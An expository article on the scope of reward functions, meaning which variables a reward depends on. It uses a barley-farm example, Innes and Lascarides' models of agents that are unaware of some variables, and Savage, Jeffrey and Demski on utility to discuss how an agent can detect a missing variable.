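# Reward-function scope: which variables a reward depends on, and what an agent does when it does not know them all

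## What the scope of a reward function is

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. AI researchers use reward functions to state what a decision-making program should achieve. Economists and decision theorists call much the same thing a utility function. The number rarely depends on everything, and the variables it does depend on make up the function's *scope*. For example, a barley farmer's satisfaction with a season may depend on the size of the crop and the quality of the grain, but not on the colour of the barn door.

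In most of the mathematics of decision-making, the scope is given in advance. Whoever sets up the problem lists the relevant variables, and the agent (the person or program that has to choose) works from that list. If the list leaves out a relevant variable, the agent can reason correctly from its own reward function and still choose badly. What the agent can do about this depends on exactly what it doesn't know.

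### The parts of a decision problem

A *state* describes how things are, and an *action* is something the agent can do. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each observation the agent might make before acting. After the action, the world is in a new state $s$, and the reward $R(s)$ is the number assigned to that state.

Since the agent usually can't be sure which state will follow, it compares actions by their expected reward: the reward of each possible state, weighted by the probability of that state. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, write this, for an action $a$ and observations $e$, as

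$$EU(a \mid e) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a, e)\, R(s).$$

The optimal policy always takes the action with the largest sum. The *policy error* of any other policy is how much less expected reward it gets than the optimal one.

This describes a single choice followed by a single reward. In a *Markov decision process*, the agent makes a series of choices, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards often counting for less. Scope means the same thing in both settings, so a one-shot problem is enough to explain it.

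### Rewards over variables

Outside toy problems nobody lists states one by one. Instead one picks a set of variables $\mathcal{X} = \{X_1, \dots, X_n\}$ and describes a state by giving each of them a value: rain yes, soil sandy, yield high, and so on. Researchers call a decision problem in this form *factored*. The reward function then needs only some of the variables, and Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, define it as

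$$R : v(\text{scope}(R)) \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad \text{scope}(R) \subseteq \mathcal{X},$$

where $v(\cdot)$ stands for all the joint assignments of values to a set of variables. Put as a condition: if two states agree on every variable in the scope, they have the same reward, whatever the other variables do.

Any set of variables that meets this condition still meets it after the barn door is added, so "the" scope has to mean the smallest such set. There is only one smallest set if every combination of values is possible. Suppose sets A and B each suffice to fix the reward. Take two states $x$ and $y$ that agree wherever A and B overlap, and build a third state $z$ that copies $x$ on A and $y$ on B. Then $z$ has the same reward as $x$, because they agree on A, and the same reward as $y$, because they agree on B. So $x$ and $y$ have the same reward, which means the overlap alone suffices. This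 argument can fail when some combinations are impossible. If bad press and an angry letter from the council always arrive together, the mixed state $z$ never occurs, and no amount of experience on the farm will show which of the two affects the reward.

Innes and Lascarides write $\text{scope}_+(R)$ for the set of variables on which the reward actually depends, and $\text{scope}_t(R)$ for the set on which it depends according to the agent's model at time $t$. A variable in the first set but not the second is a *missing variable*. They assume that $\text{scope}_0(R) \subseteq \text{scope}_+(R)$, so the agent may start with too few variables but never with a wrong one. This rules out, for example, a farmer who starts out thinking that the phase of the moon makes a season good or bad.

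The scope of a reward function contains only the variables the reward depends on directly. In the barley problem of Innes and colleagues, pesticide leads to bad press with probability 0.5 if the neighbours are already concerned about it and 0.01 if they aren't. Bad press is in the scope, but pesticide and local concern are not, although local concern matters when choosing whether to spray. So an agent can have the scope exactly right and still lack information it needs for a good decision. An agent can also do well without knowing some of the variables outside the scope. In one simulated run, the agent never discovered the variables for weeds and infestation, and instead drew a direct link from the prevalence of insects to the yield. Across the simulations, agents of this type came close to the optimal policy.

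*Scope* is an established term in work on large Markov decision processes, but conventions differ somewhat between papers. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) defines scope over both states and actions, so an action can be in the scope, for example when the reward depends on the price of the pesticide. The agents of Innes and colleagues have preferences over outcomes only. In *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020), the reward is an average of several small rewards, each with its own scope, and the learner observes each one separately. The small rewards may also be random, in which case the variables in the scope determine the probabilities of different rewards rather than the reward itself. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) instead assumes that the reward is deterministic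 and never changes over time. This assumption matters because without it an unexpected reward may just be noise.

### Why not put everything in

Letting a reward depend on every variable makes it harder to learn, because each added two-valued variable doubles the number of cells in the reward table. Innes and colleagues tested their agents on random problems with fourteen such variables, five of them in the true scope, and let the agents learn from 3,000 pieces of evidence. A table over all fourteen variables has $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ cells, so at least 13,384 of them would have remained unfilled. A table over the five variables that matter has only 32 cells.

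They also ran a version of the agent that included every variable it knew in the reward function. It ran out of memory or time in 70 to 100 per cent of the simulations, depending on the problem. This version had also stopped discarding unlikely causal structures, so the failures can't all be attributed to the larger reward table. Small scopes help with planning as well as learning. According to *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), functions restricted to a few variables let a planner look a step ahead efficiently even when the number of states is exponentially large.

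A reward function with a small scope gives the same reward to all states with the same values for those few variables. If the scope is too small, some of those states are better than others.

### The barley farm

The original barley problem has five action variables and thirteen state variables. Its reward depends on yield, protein, fungus and bad press, but the agent initially knows about only yield and protein. Each of the sixteen rewards in the specification equals 10, plus 5 for high yield and 5 for high protein, minus 10 for fungus and 20 for bad press.

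A much smaller farm, adapted from that one, is easier to keep in one's head. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. The farmer makes one decision each season, whether to spray her barley with pesticide, and the season's reward is

$$R = 10 \times \text{GoodYield} - 15 \times \text{BadPress},$$

where each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. The true scope is {GoodYield, BadPress}. The farmer's scope is {GoodYield}.

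| | Chance of good yield | Chance of bad press | Reward the farmer expects | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 | 3 |
| Don't spray | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

By her own calculation she should spray, since $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ beats $10 \times 0.6 = 6$. But bad press from spraying loses her $15 \times 0.4 = 6$ on average, which leaves 3. Her policy error is therefore $6 - 3 = 3$ per season. Her probabilities, her arithmetic and her beliefs about how pesticide affects the yield are all correct.

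Given her action, good yield and bad press are independent. If she sprays every season, 54 per cent of seasons bring a good yield and no bad press (reward 10), 36 per cent bring both (−5), 6 per cent bring neither (0), and 4 per cent bring a poor yield and bad press (−15). Without independence these proportions would change, but the average reward would still be 3 because the reward is a sum. In the 60 per cent of seasons without bad press, the reward is exactly what her own reward function gives.

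The farmer receives a reward without knowing what goes into it, much as people often know that they have had a bad year before they can say what made it bad. Innes and colleagues' agent is in the same position. It gets a number after each harvest, and when it can no longer make sense of the numbers, it can ask an *expert*, an adviser who knows the true problem, what else it cares about. The expert might answer, "You care about bad publicity".

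### Four kinds of ignorance

When the farmer sprays, she doesn't know whether this season's yield will be good. Expected reward is designed for this kind of uncertainty, where the variable is known but its value is not. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to a good yield and calculates the expected reward of spraying.

She might also know that bad press makes a season worse but not by how much, in which case she knows the variable but not its weight in the reward. Let $w$ be the amount by which bad press lowers the reward. Spraying is then worth $9 - 0.4w$ and not spraying is worth 6, so spraying is better as long as $w$ is below 7.5. A farmer who guesses 5 will wrongly spray, even though her scope is complete. But she can treat the weight like any other unknown number, assigning probabilities to its possible values and revising them as rewards come in.

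An agent may also know of a variable without knowing that its reward depends on it. Suppose the farmer reads the local paper every week and knows that it sometimes criticizes farms, but assumes that this has nothing to do with how good her season was. BadPress is then among the variables she knows but outside $\text{scope}_t(R)$. In a reward that is a weighted sum, an irrelevant variable is one with a weight of zero. But a farmer whose scope is {GoodYield} has no weight for bad press that experience could adjust, so she first has to add the variable to the scope. Innes and Lascarides therefore treat the discovery that a known variable belongs to the scope as a separate event, which may lead the agent to revise its causal model even though it has learned of no new variables.

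An agent that knows all the variables but isn't sure which ones affect the reward can at least list the possible scopes. Fourteen variables allow 16,384 (2^14) scopes, and the correct one is among them. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* addresses this setting, where the variables are known in advance but the structure is not.

Such a list doesn't help an agent that doesn't know a variable exists. In an experiment with a simulated factory, Innes and Lascarides start their agent with a single variable, whether two widgets are connected, and the agent takes connecting them to be the whole job. The reward is higher when the product matches the quality in demand, but the agent has no variable for quality, so it can't judge quality to be improbable or unimportant. The agent is *unaware* of quality rather than uncertain about it, because it has nothing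 to attach a probability to.

An unaware agent may still suspect that it is missing something. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), on how agents revise causal models, describes an agent who can't say what might surprise her but gives each action some probability of producing a surprise, and places a value on learning something she could not have foreseen. The farmer might think there is a one-in-twenty chance that spraying does something she has never thought of. This is sensible, but she can't infer from it that she should look at the newspapers, and no number of uneventful seasons can prove that her list is complete.

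The farm example fits both a farmer who dismisses bad press and one who has never conceived of it. Both have the scope {GoodYield}, and both expect a reward of 9 from spraying but get 3. To explain the gap, the farmer who dismissed bad press can compare old newspapers with her accounts. In the models of Innes and colleagues, the unaware farmer can't do this even after someone tells her about bad press, because an agent never recovers the values a variable took before the agent became aware of it.

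## Whether an agent can know the scope of its reward

Whether the farmer can ever establish that her list of variables is complete depends on what "her reward" refers to. It might be a number that someone gives her, another person's satisfaction, or her own satisfaction.

### Whose reward it is

Suppose the farmer is a tenant whose landlord pays her a bonus each autumn according to a formula he keeps secret. Her reward then comes from outside, like the score a learning program receives after each step. It can depend on anything in the formula, including things she has never heard of and things the landlord included by mistake. If he shows her the formula, she can read the reward's scope from it. Similarly, a program that gets its score from other software could sometimes be given the code. But the code shows only which of its own inputs the reward depends on. If one input is a reading from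 a moisture sensor, the reward also depends on everything that affects the reading, and nobody can list all of that by reading the code.

An agent may instead work for someone else, in which case the reward it should pursue is that person's satisfaction. In a medical example from Innes and Lascarides, the reward depends on whether the patient still has the disease and whether the treatment has side effects. A program with no variable for side effects could cure many patients and never identify why some of them were unhappy. Patients know what side effects are, so the program could learn about them by asking or by observing which treatments people refuse. But a patient may never have thought about some outcomes, and so may have no preferences about them for the program to learn.

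The barley model doesn't settle whether the farmer must know what she cares about, because it combines two readings of "reward". Formally, the agent in Innes and colleagues' model receives a number generated by a true decision problem, which exists before the agent learns anything. But the agent asks the expert "what else do I care about?", which treats the reward as the agent's own preferences. Combining the two readings does no harm in a simulation, because a programmer has written down the true reward function. Nobody has written one down for a person, and people disagree about whether a preference exists before the person can think of its object.

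### Savage's consequences and Jeffrey's propositions

The two best-known theories of rational preference assign utility to different things. The statistician Leonard Savage presented one of them in *The Foundations of Statistics*. As Gaifman and Liu describe it in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, it starts from a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference ranking of the acts. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Savage proved that if the ranking satisfies his postulates, it determines probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences.

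In Savage's framework, someone has to list the possible consequences before assigning utilities to them. If a farmer's list contains only "good yield" and "poor yield", then a good yield with bad press is the same consequence as a good yield without it and has the same utility, so she can't care about the difference within the model. Whether she knows the scope of her reward is therefore a trivial question within the model. Outside it, the question becomes whether she drew up the right list, which Savage's postulates don't address.

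The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without the separate list. In his theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the central theorem, an agent gives both a probability and a desirability to propositions, such as "I spray and the yield is good". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes this as a single space for all propositions, including those about the agent herself. The main requirement is that desirabilities average correctly. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then

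$$D(A \lor B) = \frac{P(A)\,D(A) + P(B)\,D(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Until the farmer thinks of bad press, she can't entertain any proposition about it, so none has a desirability for her. She assigns 10 to "I spray and the yield is good". Once she thinks of bad press, she can split this proposition into a part with bad press (probability 0.4) and a part without it (0.6), and the probability-weighted average of their values must equal the value of the whole. She could keep 10 for the part without bad press, assign −5 to the other part, and lower the whole to $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 4$. Or she could keep 10 for the whole. If bad press still makes a difference of 15, the parts are then worth 16 and 1, since $0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 1 = 10$. Both assignments are coherent, so Jeffrey's theory allows her to add a new variable, but its averaging rule doesn't determine which of her old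 numbers she should keep.

### Demski on utility without basic variables

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski builds on Jeffrey's approach in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which argues against a view he calls reductive utility. In this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a computable function from worlds to numbers. The basic variables are then the facts of fundamental physics, whatever they turn out to be. If an agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a procedure for recognizing beauty in an arrangement of particles. By this standard, someone who loves sunsets but knows no physics doesn't know which basic variables her utility depends on.

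Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. Utilities attach directly to events, which play the role of Jeffrey's propositions. A "world" would be an event that settles every question, but the theory doesn't require such events to exist. The axioms assume that any event can be split further, although Demski doubts that Jeffrey was committed to this as a philosophical position. If events can always be split further, there is no complete list of variables for the agent to know.

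The agent may still care about only finitely many things. If the farmer splits her seasons by yield, then by press coverage, then by the colour of the barn door and so on, and the desirability never changes after the second split, then two variables are enough to fix her reward. But she can't establish this by checking, because there is always another split to try. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences in this framework don't determine a single probability function. So even a complete record of her preferences might not let an outside observer separate how much she minds bad press from how likely she thinks it is.

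Demski's other argument is about computation. An agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does, and it may press on any day. Described day by day, this utility has an infinite scope, since a press on any day could make the difference. A program that checks the days one by one will stop if it finds a press, but will search forever if there is none, so the utility isn't computable as a function of whole worlds. The agent can still keep a running estimate of its expected utility without evaluating a complete history. For illustration, if it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, and spreads the rest over the days, with 1/4 on the first day, 1/8 on the second and so on, its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two.

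One could reduce the infinite scope to a single variable, "the button is pressed at some point", but the agent could never observe that this variable is false. The size of a scope therefore depends on which variables we use to describe the world, and a description with fewer variables may include some whose values no experience can determine.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment theory, wrote a critical review of Demski's post. She agrees that an agent shouldn't have to define its preferences over microscopic physics, but argues that it can still have a utility function without doing so, and doubts that anyone needs uncomputable ones. She also thinks Jeffrey's framework is at best a hint of a solution until someone specifies the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability. This objection matters most here, because the farmer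 who has just learned about bad press still needs to know whether the answer is 4 or 10, even though Demski makes a good case that an agent can have preferences without a finished list of variables.

### Preferences before discovery

Suppose the farmer first understands what bad press is in her tenth season, and finds that she minds it a lot. Did she already mind it in her ninth?

One view is that she already had the preference, as a disposition she had never knowingly exercised, much as a sugar lump is soluble before anyone drops it into water. The best argument for this view is that in earlier seasons her reward was already 15 lower whenever there was bad press. Perhaps customers were cooler and the neighbours stopped greeting her, and she had a miserable winter without knowing why. If the press makes the same difference before and after she learns about it, the simplest explanation is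 that her preferences didn't change. This view also explains why she would say that spraying had been a mistake, and not just that she no longer likes it.

The other view is that the farmer formed the preference when she made the discovery. The best argument for it is that her reaction might depend on how she found out. If a weeping neighbour shows her the article, she may end up minding bad press at 15, in which case she should stop spraying. If she first hears of it from a brother who thinks all newspapers are a joke, she may settle permanently at 2, in which case she should carry on. Unlike a sugar lump, which dissolves whichever glass it lands in, she could have ended up at either number. She was disposed to acquire either preference, and it is hard to see what would make one of them hers before the discovery.

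The orthodox theory of choice is compatible with both views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, it concerns whether an agent's attitudes fit together and sets aside which desires are appropriate. Richard Bradley's *Revising Incomplete Attitudes*, which a commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends, treats ignorance as one possible cause of incomplete attitudes. On that account, the farmer had a gap in her attitudes earlier, so there is no need to claim that she had a hidden preference.

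I think the sensible test is whether the variable left traces before the discovery.

If the farmer's reward changed with the press before she could name it, the first view fits better. If nothing in her life had ever responded to something, such as a distant use of her barley that she had never imagined, she may have had no preference about it to discover. She can be wrong about a preference that was there all along, just as she can be wrong about the landlord's formula. If preferences form on discovery, she can know today's scope fairly easily, because it contains only things she can already think of, but she learns nothing from it about what she will care about next year.

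The models of Innes and Lascarides assume the first view, since the true reward function is fixed from the start. When their agent discovers a variable, it keeps its old estimates of how good each state is. In effect, it starts by guessing that the new variable makes no difference, and later rewards can correct that guess.

### One season can refute a scope

From here on, suppose that the reward does follow a fixed rule, whether this is a landlord's formula, a patient's settled wishes or a disposition the farmer had all along. Suppose also that the rule is deterministic, so that the same values of the variables in the true scope always give the same reward. Here are four invented seasons in which the farmer sprayed, as a well-informed neighbour might have recorded them:

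| Season | GoodYield | LocalConcern | BadPress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −15 |

A scope *fits* a record if some reward function over that scope gives every season its actual reward. This happens exactly when no two seasons have the same values for every variable in the scope but different rewards. Two such seasons would require the function to have two values for the same input. If no such pair exists, the function can assign each recorded input its actual reward and any value to inputs that never came up.

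Seasons 1 and 3 show that the farmer's scope, {GoodYield}, is incomplete. Both have a good yield, but their rewards are 10 and −5. If {GoodYield} contained every variable the reward depends on, the two rewards would be the same.

One new season is enough to rule out {GoodYield} as a scope, but only because she can compare it with an earlier one. If season 3 had been her first, she could have concluded that good yields are worth −5. That season would have contradicted her belief about the reward function, that good yields are worth 10, but it would not have ruled out {GoodYield} as a scope.

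Refuting a scope also refutes every subset of it, because seasons that agree on a set of variables agree on each of its subsets. So if two seasons agree on all the variables the farmer knows but differ in reward, every scope she could build from those variables is wrong. Innes and colleagues use this to distinguish a reward function that includes too few of the known variables from a vocabulary that is too small. In the second case, the farmer can deduce that she is unaware of something, but not what it is.

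Later discoveries can't undo a refutation. Innes and Lascarides express this by treating each trial as evidence that some state matches what the agent observed and has exactly the reward it received. This stays true however many variables the agent learns about afterwards.

This reasoning assumes that the rule is deterministic and unchanging. If the farmer's tastes shifted between seasons 1 and 3, the two rewards could differ even if the reward depended on no further variable in the world. Adding the season's number to the scope would allow for this, but no two seasons have the same number, so the scope would fit every possible record and give her no basis for predicting next year's reward. Irrelevant variables cause a milder form of the same problem. If she wrongly includes the phase of the moon, two seasons must also match on that phase before they can refute the scope.

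### No record can show that a scope is complete

Suppose the farmer has learned about bad press, and her scope is {GoodYield, BadPress}. This scope fits all four seasons, which together cover every combination of the two variables, but she still can't conclude that no variable is missing from it.

Part of the reason is that adding a variable to a valid model always gives another valid model, as Innes and colleagues note. A reward function can be extended this way by keeping its old values and ignoring the new variable. But a function that ignores the barn door doesn't have the barn door in its scope, so showing that a variable could be missing requires a reward function that depends on it and still fits the record.

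Such a function is easy to construct. Suppose that fungus has never struck this farm, and compare

$$R = 10 \times \text{GoodYield} - 15 \times \text{BadPress}$$

with

$$R' = 10 \times \text{GoodYield} - 15 \times \text{BadPress} - 10 \times \text{Fungus}.$$

Fungus is 0 in every recorded season, so the two functions agree on all of them. But they have different scopes, and they disagree about the first season with fungus. The same construction works for any finite record, using any event that could happen but hasn't yet. This includes events the farmer is unaware of, which she can't put on a list of things to watch for.

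Waiting forever doesn't help either if the farmer never sprays. There is then never any bad press, her rewards are always 10 or 0, and the wrong scope {GoodYield} fits even an infinite record of seasons. If she doesn't know that pesticide exists, she can't spray, and her reward function is correct for every state she can reach. When a salesman tells her about pesticide, her scope becomes dangerously small, even though her preferences haven't changed.

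Innes and Lascarides prove that an agent's learned reward function eventually equals the true one for all states that the agent can reach with the actions it knows. The proof assumes, among other things, that an expert answers the agent's questions. It doesn't give the agent a way to tell when the two functions match, so the agent could have the right reward function without grounds for being certain of it.

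After 30 seasons without a surprise, the farmer can reasonably think that surprises are rare under her present way of farming. If each season had an independent 10 per cent chance that a missing variable would produce an inexplicable reward, the chance of 30 seasons in a row without one would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent. However, she has learned very little about how bad a rare surprise would be.

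### Two scopes that fit equally well

In the four seasons above, the neighbours were concerned exactly when there was bad press. Swap one variable for the other in the reward function, and every recorded season keeps its reward. So {GoodYield, LocalConcern} and {GoodYield, BadPress} both fit, and they are the same size. Blends fit as well. For any number $a$ between 0 and 1, the function

$$10 \times \text{GoodYield} - 15\,\big(a \times \text{BadPress} + (1-a) \times \text{LocalConcern}\big)$$

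gives all four rewards correctly.

The farmer needs a season that distinguishes the two scopes. Suppose the yield is good and the neighbours are concerned, but the papers print nothing. A reward of 10 refutes {GoodYield, LocalConcern}, because season 3 had the same yield and the same concern but a reward of −5. A reward of −5 refutes {GoodYield, BadPress}, because season 1 had a good yield, no bad press and a reward of 10. A reward of 2.5 refutes both scopes, and on the blended formula it means that local concern and bad press matter equally. In the first two cases, the scope that is not refuted could still lack a variable such as fungus.

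If the two variables can never differ, it may not matter in practice which one the farmer cares about. It does matter if they have always coincided so far but could differ later. If she wrongly thinks that she minds only the press coverage, she might pay a publicist to keep her out of the papers, go on spraying, and find that she is as unhappy as before.

### What could settle the question

An obvious reply is that the agent should prefer the simplest scope that fits the evidence. Innes and colleagues call this principle Minimality. The agent keeps the smaller model by default and adds variables and connections only when the evidence justifies them. Innes and Lascarides build this preference into the prior in their version for sequences of decisions. With the setting they use, each extra causal parent of a variable makes a structure nine times less probable before the agent sees any data.

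A bias towards simple causal structures helps an agent learn. The default agent of Innes and colleagues had a final policy error of 0.34 on the random problem where it did best, with rewards that ranged from 0 to 50. An agent with a weaker bias ended at 0.49, and one that put every known variable into the reward and stopped pruning structures ended at 1.21. On the problem where the default agent did worst, the errors were 0.97, 1.08 and 1.30, and the gap between the first two could easily be due to chance. Crashed runs may account for part of the last agent's error, since the experimenters scored them by the model the agent had when it crashed, before it had seen all the evidence.

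None of this is a reason to think that the simplest scope is the true one. An agent that prefers simpler scopes will tend to err by leaving variables out. For example, it will choose {GoodYield, BadPress} over the same scope with fungus added, which is wrong if fungus matters. It also can't use simplicity to choose between LocalConcern and BadPress, since each gives a scope of two variables. And what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. If the farmer defines a variable "good season" as whatever makes her reward high, she has a one-variable scope that fits everything but is useless. To rely on simplicity, she has to trust that her reward is simple in the terms she uses.

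Intervention works better than observation when variables happen to coincide, because it can produce combinations that would otherwise take a very long time to arise, or never would. The farmer could persuade the editor to leave her alone in a year when the neighbours are worried, and see how the season turns out. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, describes a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier, so it can't learn which balls belong in which bin by watching them, but it can by weighing one of each.

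But the farmer can only separate variables that she can think of and can change. She also has to trust that she changed nothing else. If she bribes the editor, she may have a bad season because she feels guilty, and wrongly conclude that she cares about her neighbours' worries. Some experiments are not worth running just to get the answer. Kosoy also gives an example with rewards so thoroughly hidden that no experiment could reveal them.

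An expert can introduce a variable the farmer may never have heard of, as in the answer "You care about bad publicity". If she is choosing between press and concern, this answer shows that her reward depends on press, but it doesn't rule out concern or complete the list. Innes and colleagues point out that the answer is true even though it leaves out fungus, which the farmer also cares about.

The farmer could ask an expert whether her reward depends on anything else. In the formal language of Innes and colleagues, "nothing" is a legitimate answer to this kind of question, and if the expert knew the whole problem, that answer would establish that the scope is complete. But their agent asks only when its current reward function has already failed, so there is always something to add and the expert never answers "nothing". Under a different protocol, the agent could ask at any time. It could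 then be as sure of its scope as it was that the expert was honest, competent and fully informed, all of which the models assume. They also assume that the agent can observe a variable as soon as it has heard the name. A human expert who answered "nothing" would mean only that they couldn't think of anything else. And if the reward is the farmer's own satisfaction, she would have to accept that someone else knows better than she does what she cares about.

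Finally, one can make a closed-world assumption, which is that the list of candidate variables is complete. Refuting all but one of finitely many scopes then proves that the remaining one is right. If yield, concern and press are the only candidates, there are eight combinations of their values, and a farmer who has seen the reward for each combination knows her scope for certain. She needs all eight, since any combination she hasn't seen could be the one where a further variable matters. Research on factored decision problems with unknown structure makes this kind of assumption. Innes and colleagues assume less, since their agent starts with no wrong variables but may be missing others.

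The assumption is reasonable for a board game, or for a simulation whose author can list the variables. Savage thought his theory was valid only in what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds*, by the economist Ken Binmore, explains the idea with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. A farm with neighbours and newspapers is a large world. If the farmer assumes otherwise, then the first time two seasons match on every variable on her list but differ in reward, she will have to blame her bookkeeping or bad luck, because she has already ruled out the correct explanation, which is that the reward depends on a variable she didn't list.

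## Noticing a missing variable in the rewards received

If the rule behind the rewards never changes, two seasons that match on every variable in the scope but have different rewards show that the scope is missing a variable. Innes and Lascarides' agent checks for such a pair after every trial, and the farmer could do the same with her accounts. How soon she finds one depends on what she does with her fields. The exact test is useless if luck affects her rewards at all.

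### The contradiction test

Suppose the agent is aware of the variables $\mathcal{X}^t$ at time $t$. It sees the state $s_t$ only as far as those variables describe it, and then receives a reward $r_t$. From this it records

$$\exists s:\quad s[\mathcal{X}^t] = s_t[\mathcal{X}^t] \quad\text{and}\quad R_+(s) = r_t,$$

where $s[\mathcal{X}^t]$ stands for the values that a state $s$ gives to the known variables, and $R_+$ is the true reward function. The farmer's third season, for example, tells her that some state with a good yield is worth −5, but not which one.

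The agent then looks for a reward function on its current scope that makes all these statements true. In the barley version, Innes and colleagues use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions. For each "some state", the solver may choose any state that the agent can describe and that matches the observation, but states with the same values for the variables in the scope must get the same reward. If the solver finds a solution, the agent uses it to fill in its reward table, putting 0 wherever it has no evidence. If there is no solution, the scope is too small, and the agent asks the expert what is missing.

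The farmer's records from before she learned about bad press don't show whether there was any, so the solver may give each of those seasons whichever value makes the rewards fit. But one yes-or-no variable splits "good yield" into only two cases, each with one reward. If her earlier good harvests brought rewards of 10, −5 and 0, she knows as soon as she hears about bad press that something else is missing too. In general, $k$ different rewards for the same observed values require at least $\log_2 k$ further two-valued variables.

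Advice can also refute a scope. When the expert says that another action would have been better, the agent records that some state is worth more than the reward it just received. Suppose the farmer's first two seasons both bring bad press, with a poor yield in the first (−15) and a good one in the second (−5). Both rewards fit the scope {GoodYield}, so she concludes that good yields are worth −5. Then the expert tells her that she would have done better not to spray. Some state must therefore be worth more than −5, but a function of yield alone has only two values, and her two seasons have already fixed them at −15 and −5. So {GoodYield} fails even though no two of her seasons had the same yield.

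### What the lemma guarantees

The proof by Innes and Lascarides that the learned reward function eventually becomes correct concerns an agent that runs this test. After some trial $K$, its function equals $R_+$ for every state, and it stays that way. The lemma needs several conditions:

- The reward is deterministic and never changes.
- The agent's initial scope may be too small but contains no wrong variables.
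- The agent knows all the available actions and keeps trying them, by choosing at random with some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$.
- The expert answers truthfully.

The version for sequences of decisions covers only the states the agent can reach, and it drops the condition that the agent knows every action. For this version, Innes and Lascarides also assume that the optimal policy always ends an episode, whatever its starting state.

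A rough argument shows why such a result should hold. Random choices keep bringing the agent back to every reachable state. Each time, the reward either fits the agent's current reward function, fills a gap in it, or contradicts it. After a contradiction, the agent asks a question, and a truthful answer adds a variable from the true scope. That scope is finite, so only finitely many contradictions can require a new variable. After the last of them, the function must agree with every reward that keeps coming up.

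The lemma gives no upper limit for $K$, so an agent that explores very little may satisfy every condition and still have the wrong reward function for an impractically long time.

### How long the farmer has to wait

When the farmer sprays and gets a good yield, her reward is 10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. She sees no contradiction among $n$ such harvests only if all of them escaped bad press or all of them had it, so the probability of noticing nothing is

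$$0.6^n + 0.4^n.$$

This is 0.52 for two harvests, about 0.088 for five and about 0.006 for ten. On average she needs a little over three good harvests to see both rewards. If her records already include a good yield from an unsprayed year, she knows what a season without bad press is worth, and the $0.4^n$ term drops out.

Rarer problems take much longer to notice. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a contradiction, she needs 7 good harvests if the chance of bad press is 0.4, but 29 if it is 0.1 and 299 if it is 0.01. The size of the loss does not affect these numbers, so a variable that causes a loss of 15,000 once in a hundred seasons is as hard to detect by this test as one that causes a loss of 15 just as often.

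If she never sprays, the contradiction never appears. Suppose she avoids pesticide out of habit but chooses at random whether to spray in a tenth of her seasons, the exploration rate in Innes and Lascarides's experiments. She then sprays in one season out of twenty, and spraying leads to bad press in 2 per cent of all seasons, so she waits about 50 seasons for the first surprise.

The farmer's scope {GoodYield} leads her to overrate spraying, so she sprays and soon learns from the rewards that she was wrong. A missing variable can go unnoticed for much longer if it makes an action better than it looks. Suppose that leaving a strip of land unplanted would bring skylarks, which would delight her, but she has never thought about birds. She expects the strip only to lower the yield, so she never leaves one and never receives a reward that would reveal her mistake.

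### What averaging hides

When two matching cases give different rewards, most learning programs average the rewards instead of treating the difference as a contradiction. If the farmer does this, she can collect evidence forever and still make the wrong choice.

Suppose she sprays in half of her seasons and records the average reward for good and poor yields. Sprayed seasons with a good yield average $10 - 0.4 \times 15 = 4$, and unsprayed ones are always worth 10. Good yields are more common in sprayed seasons, in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, so the average over all good yields is

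$$\frac{0.9 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 10}{0.9 + 0.6} = 6.4.$$

Poor yields average −6 when she sprays and 0 when she doesn't, which gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times (-6) + 0.4 \times 0}{0.1 + 0.4} = -1.2.$$

She now predicts the reward of each action from its effect on the yield:

| | Prediction from averages by yield | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spray | $0.9 \times 6.4 + 0.1 \times (-1.2) = 5.64$ | 3 |
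| Don't spray | $0.6 \times 6.4 + 0.4 \times (-1.2) = 3.36$ | 6 |

The bad press has lowered her estimate of what a good yield is worth, but she still sprays.

A different mix of seasons wouldn't help. Whatever the mix, her average reward for good yields lies between 4 and 10, and her average reward for poor yields lies between −6 and 0. Good yields therefore always look better than poor ones, and spraying makes good yields more likely. Her model lets pesticide affect the reward only through the yield, so it can't represent the harm pesticide does.

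If she sprays every season, her averages are 4 and −6, and she predicts $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-6) = 3$ for spraying. She does get 3 on average, so her forecasts look accurate. For not spraying she predicts 0, when the truth is 6, and she has no data to correct this. People often validate a model by checking whether its predictions are right on average for the policy in use, and here that check would approve a model that recommends the worse action.

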